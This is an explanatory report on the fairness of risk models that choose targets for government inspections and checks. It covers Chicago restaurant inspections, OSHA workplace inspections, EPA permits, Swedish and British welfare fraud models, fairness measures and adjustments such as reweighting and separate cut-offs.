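The model is a logistic regression, like the French one, trained on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. It predicts whether an inspector will cite at least one of 14 critical violations, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. Ten variables describe the business and its surroundings, including past violations, the time since the last inspection, the weather and nearby burglaries. In a simulation with 1,637 later inspections, inspectors following the model's order would have found critical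 violations about seven days earlier on average.

The six remaining variables record which group of inspectors a restaurant dealt with. The city sorted inspectors into six groups with colour names to protect their identities. These variables had by far the most influence on the score. A violation at the last visit multiplied the odds of a new one by about 1.5 at most, while moving a restaurant from the brown group to the purple group multiplied them by 17. A restaurant with a 5% risk under an inspector from the brown group would therefore have a 48% risk under one from the purple group, even if nothing else changed.

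In the simulation, the model placed all 99 restaurants that purple inspectors had last visited among the first 234 inspections. Kannan and colleagues consider this unfair because restaurants cannot choose their inspector and could rank high even after a clean inspection. But they could not rule out that purple inspectors had inspected worse restaurants.

Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, tested this by looking at restaurants that more than one group had inspected.

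| Inspector group | Inspections with a critical violation, all restaurants | Same, restaurants another group also inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.8% | 40.2% |
| Blue | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| Orange | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Green | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Yellow | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Brown | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Pairs of visits to the same restaurant give better evidence than the table, because purple and brown inspectors may have shared their restaurants with different groups. Purple inspectors often found a critical violation where a brown inspector had just found none, and the reverse was much rarer. The inspectors themselves are therefore the main cause of the difference. Some brown inspectors may have helped owners fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it, so they were not necessarily careless. Chicago is not unusual in this respect. Kannan and colleagues cite a study of Tennessee that found large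 differences among 190 inspectors who had each done at least 100 inspections.

### Who loses when strict inspectors go first

Purple inspectors did 98% of their inspections in the centre and north of the city, while Brown inspectors did about 80% of theirs in the west, northwest and southwest. Singh and colleagues simulated 16 periods of 60 days and found that, under the inspectors' actual order, violations were found at about the same time in every region. Under the model's order, violations were found sooner than average in four of the nine regions and at least ten days later than average in two.

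The two studies identify different groups that the same ranking can harm, and both can be right. Kannan and colleagues consider it unfair to restaurants with a strict inspector, which bear the burden of an early visit they may not deserve. Singh and colleagues are more concerned about people who live near restaurants with a lenient inspector, because a dangerous kitchen there stays undiscovered for longer. Neither harm is very large in this case, because the model changes only the order of visits and every restaurant is still inspected.

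The ranking also makes the model look better than it is. When strict inspectors go first, the city records more violations early, even if the kitchens they visit are no more dangerous than the rest. A restaurant that a brown inspector passed may be dirtier than one that a purple inspector cited. Kannan and colleagues also found no clear sign that the model succeeded after 2015. If it had caught problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should have found fewer violations, but they found more. City staff thought changes to the inspection programme could explain the increase.

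Removing the inspector variables and retraining the model reduced the differences but did not eliminate them, because other variables acted as proxies for the inspector. Singh and colleagues got a more equal result by keeping the original model but using it only to rank restaurants within each inspector group's list. Each group then does as many inspections a day as before, but starts with its riskiest restaurants. This gives up some of the apparent gain in speed, but it is more realistic, because a single citywide ranking would give purple inspectors most of the early work and leave brown inspectors waiting.

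Singh and colleagues expected the regional differences to disadvantage some racial groups, because Chicago is highly segregated. They found only small differences by race and income, and they treat this result as inconclusive. They assumed that the people affected by a restaurant's hygiene are those who live near it, which is a rough guess for a city where people often eat near work.

### Complaints and online reviews

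Customers can report problems between inspections, but they do not report all restaurants equally. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho showed that using consumer data to choose restaurants for inspection can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. According to their summary in Food Safety News (2019), they combined more than 77,000 inspections in New York with food-poisoning complaints to the city, and over 13,000 inspections in the Seattle area with 152,000 Yelp reviews. Asian restaurants were more likely to attract complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score.

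Prejudice can influence which restaurants people blame for food poisoning. Symptoms usually take days to appear, but people tend to blame their last meal, and those who already think of Asian food as dirty may be quicker to blame an Asian restaurant. Using a model trained to treat complaints as signs of danger then leads to more inspections of Asian restaurants.

Altenburger and Ho think it unlikely that the extra complaints reflect real problems that inspectors miss, because most of the risk is in the kitchen, where customers cannot see it. However, their comparison uses inspection scores to measure hygiene, and the Chicago case shows that these can depend heavily on the inspector. The comparison would overstate customers' bias if inspectors were more lenient towards Asian restaurants, and understate it if they were harsher.

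Reviews still have some value. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, a working paper on New York restaurants, found that they are more informative about food temperature and pests, which customers experience directly, than about other aspects of hygiene. Food temperature was also the most common critical violation in Chicago. A health department could reasonably give more weight to a review that mentions a mouse than to one that calls a restaurant dirty. Altenburger and Ho suggest that review sites ask for details such as symptoms, their timing and what else the person ate.

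Correcting the bias statistically is harder. Altenburger and Ho examined a method that includes the sensitive characteristic, here the type of restaurant, when training the model. This separates its effect from that of the other variables. The method then averages over that characteristic when calculating scores, so that it no longer directly changes a restaurant's rank. They found that this can fail if the groups' data differ so much that the model has to extrapolate to combinations that are rare in the data, and that common machine-learning methods make the problem worse. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) nevertheless proposes combining reviews with inspection history to schedule visits.

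Some differences between cuisines also appear in inspectors' own findings. Tomlinson (2024), in *Evidence-Based Approaches to Promoting Health Equity in Retail Food Safety*, reports that several studies found more violations at independent ethnic restaurants, which led to more inspections. Language barriers and misunderstandings of the food code may explain some of the violations. If so, the hazard is real and extra visits may be justified, but guidance in the owner's language could prevent more violations and burden the restaurant less.

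### Workplace inspections chosen by lot

The restaurant studies measure success by how many violations inspectors find. For workplace safety, researchers have been able to measure whether inspections prevent injuries. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the OSHA programme that left out small workplaces. Each year, OSHA listed the roughly 3,500 surveyed workplaces with the highest injury rates and put the next 7,000 on a second list. A local office entered how many workplaces it could inspect, and software drew that number at random from the office's part of the list.

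The draw let the researchers compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. They used 6,977 cases from 2001 to 2010 in which the software had picked a workplace and 9,164 in which it had not. They estimate that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The benefit to society was about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

The effect may be smaller. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports that the researchers' pre-planned analysis found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, or 4%, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis covers a shorter period and does not adjust for workplaces that were not selected in the first draw but were inspected later. Preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000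 at the researchers' cost per injury, more than ten times the cost of an inspection.

The researchers then estimated what the same number of inspections could have achieved under other selection rules. They trained models on half of the randomised cases, tested them on the other half and repeated this 250 times with different splits. The table shows the results, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

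| Workplaces OSHA inspects | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted reduction from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

OSHA relied on injury rates from two years earlier, which can be high because of a single bad year. Averaging over four years fixes much of this problem. The third rule targets injuries that an inspector can prevent, because a workplace with many injuries may not have many preventable ones. In practice, this change of target added little. A simple average that any employer can understand achieves most of the gain, so OSHA would have trouble arguing that it needs a complex model that puts some firms at a disadvantage.

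These figures are all totals of injuries prevented, and choosing inspections by total can favour workers at large firms. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 full-time workers, while Johnson and colleagues' models predict the number of injuries at each workplace. Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers has 40 injuries a year and a foundry with 50 workers has six. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at either, it prevents 3.6 a year at the warehouse and about 0.5 at the foundry. But a foundry worker is three times as likely to get hurt, and an agency that always chooses by the total may never inspect the foundry. Whether that is fair depends on whether OSHA owes workers the greatest total reduction in injuries or similar protection wherever they work.

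Selection by injury rate also depends on employers' honesty. If two competing factories are equally dangerous and only one records every injury, the honest one gets the inspection. The Center for Progressive Reform published an essay arguing that selecting by injury rate alone leads OSHA to many firms that follow the rules and misses others that report inaccurately. As partial protection against this, OSHA audited a random sample of survey responses, fined employers for inaccurate ones and put some firms with very low reported rates on its inspection list to check their records. The audits found little misreporting, but they could not reveal injuries that workers had never told their employer about.

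### Water pollution and the people living nearby

Neighbours of a polluting plant depend on inspectors even more than workers do, because they often cannot tell what is in the water. *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) examines a plan by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to halve the rate of serious violations of the Clean Water Act between 2019 and 2022. The EPA had asked university researchers to explore how machine learning could help it choose which facilities to deal with first.

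The plan covered only facilities with an individual permit, which is written for one site. It left out about 38,000 facilities with a general permit, which covers many similar sites at once. States decide which kind to issue, and their practices differ. Among sewage treatment plants, 42% have general permits, often with pollution limits similar to those in individual permits. The plan could therefore leave out people living near a plant in one state but cover people near the same kind of plant in a neighboring state, because the two states issued different kinds of permit. On average, racial and ethnic minorities made up 24% of the population around facilities with general permits and about 19% around those with individual permits.

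The EPA may have left out facilities with general permits because only 3% of them had a recorded serious discharge violation, compared with 10.5% of other facilities. But facilities with general permits were less likely to send in their pollution reports, and the EPA cannot record a discharge violation without a report. The missing data made these facilities look safer, as it does for employers who do not log injuries.

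The plan's target also affected which neighbourhoods would benefit. The EPA wanted to reduce the share of facilities in serious violation, so a plant slightly over the threshold counted as much as one that exceeded it many times over. Benami and colleagues compared a model that predicts this yes-or-no status with one that predicts the size of the excess. To combine different pollutants, they calculated

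E = Σ pᵢ / 40 + Σ pⱼ / 20,

where pᵢ is the percentage by which a facility exceeds its limit for an ordinary pollutant such as phosphorus, and pⱼ the same for a toxic one such as lead. The numbers 40 and 20 are the percentages at which the EPA treats an excess as serious. A plant that is 80% over its phosphorus limit and 20% over its lead limit therefore scores 80/40 + 20/20 = 3.

| | Model predicts violation status | Model predicts size of excess |
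|---|---|---|
| Selected facilities in serious violation | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess (E) | 116 | 210 |
| Minority share of the surrounding population | 16.7% | 19% |

As in the tax simulations, the model with the higher hit rate found smaller violations. It also selected facilities in areas that were more rural and had fewer minority residents. The same pattern appeared when the researchers selected facilities using their actual violations, so prediction errors alone do not explain it. Household incomes near the selected facilities were about the same under both models.

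The difference of 2.3 percentage points is modest, and exceeding a limit by more does not always cause more harm. A small plant at three times its limit can release less pollution than a large one that is 10% over, and the same discharge does more damage in a stream that is already polluted. But if the EPA judged this model only by its hit rate, it would choose the version that does less to protect people living near the worst violators.

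## Measuring whether a selection is biased

A model can have a high hit rate and still treat groups unequally. Researchers use several measures of bias, and the same selection can look fair on one and unfair on another.

### Four measures and why they conflict

Suppose a benefit agency serves 1,000 tenants and 1,000 homeowners. Tenants make errors twice as often, perhaps because their housing costs change more. The agency uses one model for everyone.

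| | Formula | Tenants | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | N | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with an error | V | 200 | 100 |
| People checked | C | 250 | 125 |
| Checks that find an error | H | 100 | 50 |
| Selection rate | C / N | 25% | 12.5% |
| Hit rate | H / C | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | (C − H) / (N − V) | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Missed share | (V − H) / V | 50% | 50% |

The ratio of selection rates is 25 / 12.5 = 2, so a tenant is twice as likely to be checked as a homeowner. The agency can calculate this ratio before it has any results from the checks. But the ratio doesn't account for how often each group makes errors.

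Checks find an error in 40% of cases for both tenants and homeowners, so the difference in hit rates is zero. By this measure, the agency has not checked tenants on weaker grounds than homeowners.

The false positive rate is the chance that the agency checks someone without an error. It is more than twice as high for tenants as for the other group, so tenants who did everything right bear more of the burden of checks. The missed share is the proportion of people with an error whom the agency never checks. It is the same in both groups, so the selection satisfies equal detection.

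The last two measures require the number of people with an error, which an agency can estimate only from a random sample. Without such a sample, it can still divide the number of checks that found nothing by the number of people in the group, which gives 15% for tenants and 7.5% for homeowners. These figures are lower than the true false positive rates, but the difference is small where errors are rare.

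The measures are linked by simple arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, h its hit rate and m its missed share. People with an error whom the agency checks make up p(1 − m) of the group. Since they also make up a share h of the checks, the selection rate is p(1 − m) / h. Multiplying this by 1 − h gives the people checked for nothing, and dividing by 1 − p gives the false positive rate:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − h) / h × (1 − m)

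If h and m are the same for both groups, only the base rate p can differ. The group with the higher base rate must then have a higher selection rate and a higher false positive rate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017.

An agency that makes one measure equal for both groups therefore makes another unequal. To lower the tenants' false positive rate to 8.3%, it can check only 67 tenants who have no error. If the hit rate stays at 40%, it will find only 44 of the 200 tenants with an error and miss 78% of them, compared with 50% of the homeowners with an error. To keep missing only half of the tenants with an error, it would need a hit rate of 60% among tenants, which would require a better model for tenants than for homeowners.

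This conflict was behind a well-known American dispute. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* recounts that the developer, Northpointe, rejected both the result and the measure. Northpointe preferred to compare how often high scores correctly predicted reoffending. Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending, so both sides could be correct about their own measure.

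If two groups have the same base rate, all four measures can be equal at once, so an agency cannot explain a difference between the groups as mathematically unavoidable. The base rate is therefore the most useful number for judging a selection, but few agencies publish it by group.

### The hit-rate test

Economists have relied mainly on hit rates, the share of searches that find something. Gary Becker argued in the 1950s that people who act on prejudice harm themselves, since a prejudiced employer turns away good workers. By the same reasoning, an officer who searches members of one group on weaker suspicion will find something less often, so a lower hit rate for a group is a sign of bias against it.

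John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd turned this idea into a formal test in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001). They used 1,590 police searches of cars on a Maryland motorway between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched but only about 18% of drivers on the road. Officers found drugs in 34% of their searches of black drivers and 32% of their searches of white drivers, so the economists saw no sign of prejudice against black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which suggested that officers searched them on weaker grounds.

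The test has a known flaw: hit rates can differ between groups even when the same cut-off applies to everyone. Suppose an agency checks everyone whose risk is at least 60%. Among those checked, half of group A have a risk of 60% and half have a risk of 90%, while everyone in group B has a risk of 60%. The hit rate is 75% for group A and 60% for group B. The test therefore points to bias against group B, although the agency applied the same rule to both groups.

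The flaw can also hide bias. If the agency lowers the cut-off for group A alone and adds an equal number of cases with a risk of 30%, group A's hit rate falls to (30 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 60%. The two hit rates now match, so the test shows no bias, even though the agency checks people in group A at half the risk it requires for group B.

Knowles, Persico and Todd addressed this problem with a model in which drivers know which groups the police search and adjust their behaviour. If one group carries drugs more often, officers search it more and its members carry less, until a search of any driver is equally likely to find drugs and nobody is far above the cut-off. The assumption that people adjust in this way is debatable for drug couriers and implausible for benefit claimants, who do not know their scores and often make errors without realising it.

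An agency with a risk score can test for bias better than the police can, because it can compare people with the same score. If people with a score of about 0.60 have an error 60% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, the model overstates the second group's risk. In the earlier example, citizens with a bank account abroad scored 19%, but only 10% of them had an error. Comparing overall hit rates might miss this. However, few people have any one score, so the comparison needs a lot of checks.

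Swedish police data illustrate the simple test. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, cites a study of suspected drug offences. About 30% of cases ended with the conclusion that no crime had taken place when the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, compared with about 15% when she was born in the Nordic countries. Police may have acted on weaker suspicion against the first group, or they may have applied the same standard to both groups while the evidence against the second was more often overwhelming. The researchers also interviewed and observed officers, which helps to choose between the two explanations.

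### The Swedish parental benefit model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parents who stay home from work to care for a sick child. The agency used a machine-learning model to pick applications for investigation, and in 2017 it also investigated some applicants chosen at random. The random cases let outsiders measure bias in a way that reporters in Rotterdam could not, because the reporters had the model but not the outcomes.

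The Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF), which supervises the agency, reported in 2018 that the model did not provide equal treatment. The inspectorate had compared each group's share of the errors found in the random sample with its share of the errors found through the model. The agency rejected the conclusion and questioned whether the comparison was an accepted test. When Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later asked for the data, the agency refused, but the inspectorate gave them the same dataset.

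The data cover 6,129 investigations, 1,047 selected at random and 5,082 by the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the news story based on the data, attributes all 6,129 to the algorithm. The reporters assumed that the model had scored all 977,730 applicants that year, and estimated the size of each group from the random sample. The table gives the first group's rate divided by the second's.

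| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

A person has a foreign background here if they or both their parents were born abroad. The model disadvantaged people with a foreign background when measured by false positive rate, but people with a Swedish background when measured by hit rate, since investigations of them found errors less often. A higher base rate of errors does not fully explain why the model selected people with a foreign background so often, because they made up a larger share of those it selected than of those with errors in the random sample. Single parents in France were over-represented at the top of the ranking in the same way.

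The result for women is the hardest to defend. They did not make more errors than men in the random sample, yet the model selected them more often, and checks found less among the women it selected than among the men. All the measures suggest bias against women. The evidence is limited because the random sample included only about 587 women and 460 men. If a fifth of applicants make an error, chance could produce a difference of nearly five percentage points between samples of this size. Women's true error rate could be slightly higher than men's, but probably not by enough to explain a selection rate one and a half times as high.

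The ratios also describe small risks. The model selected about 0.5% of applicants, so even in the groups it selected most, nearly everyone was not investigated. The share of errors it missed is therefore almost useless for comparing groups. In another random sample, the agency found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. At that rate, nearly 200,000 applicants would have had an error, and the model's 5,082 cases could have caught less than 3% of them. When an agency can check so few people, comparing the share of errors it finds in each group is more informative than comparing the share it misses.

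The dataset does not separate honest mistakes from fraud, but the highest-scoring applicants went to investigators who look for intent. To estimate its losses to fraud, the agency counted any application with two or more wrong days as deliberate. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with errors were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and reported 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

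### The agency's own test and its reply

After the inspectorate's report, the agency designed its own test. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of the test and applied the test to the 2017 data. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares their share of those selected with their share of the errors found. If the gap is more than ten percentage points, the group fails this step too, and the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

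People with a degree failed the first step because their share had halved. Every other group passed it, and all groups passed the second, so the agency could have kept the model as it was.

The limits are very loose. Men would fail the first step only if their share fell from 44% to 22%. At that point the model would select three and a half women for every man, and a woman would be 2.8 times as likely as a man to be selected. The second step has a worse defect, because a small minority could never fail it by having a low hit rate. Suppose a group makes up 10% of those selected and none of the checks on it finds an error. Its share of the errors found is zero, so the gap is exactly ten points and the group passes. Comparing the hit rates directly would avoid this problem.

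The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis. Anders Viseth, the official responsible for the algorithm, replied that being investigated is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But parents might have to wait for their money during the investigation. And if selection were never a disadvantage, the agency would have had little reason to test whether the algorithm selects groups equally. Asked about this, the agency said only that the test was "appropriate". It defended the model as more accurate than random selection. That may well be true, and it is compatible with everything the reporters found.

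Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, mentions the Lighthouse article among its reasons. On 5 September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the processing it had meant to examine had ended (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)).

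The agency gave a different reason for its decision. It told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU AI Act. It added that it now receives data on absences from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. An employer's record of who was at work bears directly on whether a parent was entitled to the benefit, so the agency could have less need for a score based on resemblance to other parents. Nobody has published figures on how the new checks affect different groups, and it is not known whether the model in use in 2025 still had the faults of the one from 2017.

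### The British fairness analyses

In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checked for bias in its model for screening requests for Universal Credit advances. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis compared how often the model referred different groups to staff and the outcomes of those referrals. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities in both for every characteristic it covered: age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

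The department nevertheless had no immediate concerns about discrimination. It relied on its safeguards, mainly that a person decides every case. It had also expected more referrals of disabled people and of people aged 25 and over, since they tend to receive higher payments. That may be a good explanation, but readers could not test it because the department had blacked out which age groups the model wrongly referred more often, how nationalities differed, and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. The department argued that people might otherwise game the system, but publishing a group's false positive rate does not reveal which variables the model uses.

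Even this much took some time to become public. The department told Parliament in a written answer that bias screening of its models had found no areas of concern and that it would publish the outcomes in summer 2024. Its annual report then gave a conclusion but no results (Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*). The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

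DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) covers the year to March 2025 and describes its method as experimental. The department weighs the statistics alongside factors such as the scale of fraud and delays to legitimate payments to decide whether the model remains reasonable and proportionate. This is a sensible way to decide whether to keep a model, but it is less useful as a measurement of bias because the department sets no stated limit on how large a disparity savings could outweigh.

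The department mixes control cases with the high-risk referrals and does not tell staff the risk rating or that a model referred the case. This practice is worth copying because officials in France tended to presume fraud when a file had been selected. If British staff cannot tell the two kinds of case apart, such a presumption cannot raise the hit rate for the model's choices.

The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was satisfied after a visit and a look at classified information that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). If the same was true in 2024, the disparity between nationalities came from other variables.

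Whether a disparity is justified depends partly on the model's benefits. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the number of correctly flagged claims at about 2,300 a year, or less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances. That percentage is a share of all advances, whereas a hit rate would be a share of the claims the model referred. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot calculate the hit rate or the number of people referred unnecessarily.

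### How large a difference is too large

"Statistically significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, not that the difference is large. If a department scores 1.4 million requests, split evenly between two groups, the difference between selection rates of 1.00% and 1.04% is significant. With only 40 checks in each group, the difference between hit rates of 40% and 60% is not significant. An agency that looks only at significance will worry about trivial differences in large groups and overlook serious ones in small minorities.

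Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose setting a tolerance first and then testing whether the disparity exceeds it. They define disparity as the gap between a group's rate and a benchmark, such as the rate for everyone. Suppose the tolerance is two percentage points and a sample shows a gap of three, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of one point. By the usual approximation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true gap is at least 3 − 1.64 × 1 = 1.36 points. The auditor can conclude that a gap exists, but cannot certify that it exceeds the tolerance. If a sample four times as large showed the same gap, the standard error would halve and the lower limit would rise to 2.18 points, enough to certify a violation.

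The right standard of proof depends on what the auditor wants to do. Tang and colleagues distinguish between certifying a violation, where the main danger is a false accusation, and screening for early signs, where the main danger is missing something. For screening, they accept more false alarms near the limit. An agency monitoring its own model should use the screening standard, because a false alarm leads only to a closer look. A regulator imposing a fine should use the certification standard.

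Neither standard sets a tolerance. The Swedish agency's limits were a kind of tolerance, but the agency never explained why a group's share should be allowed to almost double.

### When nobody records ethnicity

All these measures require data on who belongs to which group, and European agencies mostly do not record ethnic origin. Complaints are a poor substitute, partly because people picked by a score may not know that the score exists. Swedish customs carried out nearly 100,000 physical checks in 2024 and received 12 complaints of discrimination based on ethnicity or age. Riksrevisionen found that seven large agencies knew of only two cases decided between 2015 and 2025 in which ethnic discrimination had been proved.

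The most accurate alternative is to link the agency's list to population registers. Statisticians can add the countries of birth of each person and their parents, and return totals that identify nobody. Algorithm Audit used national statistics in this way to examine the Dutch student grant checks. Riksrevisionen recommends grouping countries into regions, because the categories "born in Sweden" and "born abroad" are too broad. For example, if half of the people born abroad are checked at a rate of 1%, like the native population, and the other half at 3%, the average of 2% understates the rate for the second half. Birthplace registers also do not identify minorities whose families have lived in a country for generations, such as Sweden's Roma.

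Even linked data can come in a form that prevents researchers from studying combinations of characteristics. The Swedish parental benefit data came in five separate versions, one for each characteristic, which could not be combined, so the reporters could study women and people with a foreign background, but not women with a foreign background.

Where no register exists, researchers can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, as in the study of American tax audits. Mistakes in the estimate usually make a disparity look smaller. For example, a population might contain 1,000 members of a minority with a selection rate of 3% and 9,000 other people with a rate of 1%. Suppose a method based on names correctly classifies 800 of the minority but also assigns 450 of the others to it. The apparent selection rates are then 2.3% and 1.0%, and the ratio shrinks from 3 to 2.2. Mistakes can also make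 the disparity look larger if officials see the names too and react to them, because the people whose names are easiest to classify would then also be selected most often.

A third approach needs no information about ethnicity. Software sorts people into clusters by whatever the agency does record, such as age, education and type of housing, and looks for clusters with unusually many false positives. This can reveal a disadvantaged group that nobody thought to test, but it also produces false alarms. With 40 independent tests at the usual 5% level, a fair selection has an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The agency should search for clusters in one half of its data and test them in the other, or use a correction that limits the share of false alarms, as Tang and colleagues do when they audit several groups at once. Even a real cluster needs interpretation, because a description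 such as "young vocational students who live near their parents" may not reveal that the cluster overlaps with an ethnic group. The method would also miss a minority spread evenly over all the clusters.

Neighbourhoods are convenient clusters for an audit because their ethnic makeup is often public. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, tested audits of this kind in simulated cities where they knew which systems were fair. Outcomes can be concentrated in certain places for legitimate reasons, such as the local labour market, and these places may by chance coincide with minority neighbourhoods. An audit that ignored this wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair systems as biased, although it was designed to flag 5%. Using a threshold calculated for a different population raised the figure to as much as 21%. Setting the threshold separately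 for each population lowered it to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

Jafta and colleagues want regulators to declare, before anyone looks at the outcomes, how much local variation is legitimate, because someone who chooses afterwards can get whatever verdict they like. A clean audit may also prove little, since with properly set thresholds the audit detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems in their main comparison.

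Many Swedish agencies have not yet chosen a method. They told Riksrevisionen that they were unsure what data protection law allows, but most had not looked into it. Country of origin does not always count as sensitive data, and some agencies already compare people born in Sweden with people born abroad for other purposes. Only the police had used such a comparison to look for ethnic discrimination. Regeringen's *Uppdrag om stöd i myndigheters arbete med att undersöka och hantera risker* (2026) is a government commission to help agencies examine these risks.

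Some methods need no personal data. The Social Insurance Agency has had colleagues listen to each other's calls and sit in on meetings about cases. One agency discovered that caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names did not speak Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. Observation like this cannot show how large a disparity is, but it can reveal causes that selection rates cannot, such as the decision to write instead of phoning.

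## Adjusted models and random selection

An agency that finds a disparity in its selections can adjust the model or choose some or all of its cases at random. It can adjust the model by changing the weights of past cases in the training data, constraining the model during training, or keeping the scores and setting a separate quota or cut-off for each group.

### Reweighting past cases

Reweighting makes the training data look as if errors were equally common in every group. Each past case gets the weight

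w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome),

which is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it really is. In an invented example, an agency has 1,000 past checks, 400 of them on foreign nationals and 600 on citizens.

| | Past cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals with an error | 160 | 0.7 | 112 |
| Foreign nationals without an error | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
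| Citizens with an error | 120 | 1.4 | 168 |
| Citizens without an error | 480 | 0.9 | 432 |

Before weighting, 40% of the foreign nationals and 20% of the citizens have an error. After weighting, the figure is 28% for both groups, so the model no longer learns that foreign nationals make more errors. This brings the two selection rates closer together.

After reweighting, the scores no longer estimate risk. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that if a logistic regression includes group membership, reweighting moves each group's odds towards those of the whole population. In the example, it multiplies the odds by 0.58 for foreign nationals and by 1.56 for citizens. At a risk of 50%, a foreign national scores 37% and a citizen scores 61%. If the agency checks everyone who scores above 50%, it in effect checks foreign nationals whose risk is above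 63% and citizens whose risk is above 39%. Reweighting can therefore have the same effect as separate, unwritten cut-offs for each group.

Ionescu and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets. In one scenario, the event that the model predicts occurred in 13.5% of a minority and 10% of everyone else. Reweighting halved the gap in how often the model flagged the two groups, but the share of true cases it missed in the minority rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups' missed shares narrowed, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority rather than finding more in the majority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an agency that monitors only accuracy would not notice the rise in missed cases in the minority.

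The researchers were thinking of medicine, where a missed case harms the patient. A benefit claimant whose error goes unnoticed avoids a check. The missed error costs public money and burdens people in the other group, whom the agency now checks at a lower level of risk. The simulated models also used group membership as an input, which agencies often exclude. Without it, the weights work only through proxy variables, and their effect is harder to predict.

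### Constraints and separate cut-offs

A constraint changes how the model is trained. The computer still looks for the combination of variables that best predicts errors, but only among models that treat the groups equally by some chosen measure. In Black and colleagues' simulated tax audits, requiring equal detection in every income group made the audits far less productive. Requiring equal audit rates reduced productivity much less. The tax found fell from $3.05 billion to $2.75 billion, and the share of audits without a significant error rose from 3.5% to 8%.

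But audit rates still differed between the groups. The training method is meant to produce equality across all the model's predictions, while the IRS can audit only the top-ranked 0.644% of returns, where the groups can still differ. An agency should therefore check whether a constraint holds among the cases it will select.

A quota avoids this problem because it fixes the number of checks for each group directly. To find the most errors within a quota, the agency starts with the highest scores in each group and works down. If it checked someone with a 30% risk and skipped someone in the same group with a 50% risk, it could expect to find more errors by swapping them. The best way to fill a quota is therefore also to set a separate cut-off for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that separate cut-offs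 are generally the most productive way to equalise either selection rates or false positive rates. Without such a requirement, the most productive rule has a single cut-off for everyone.

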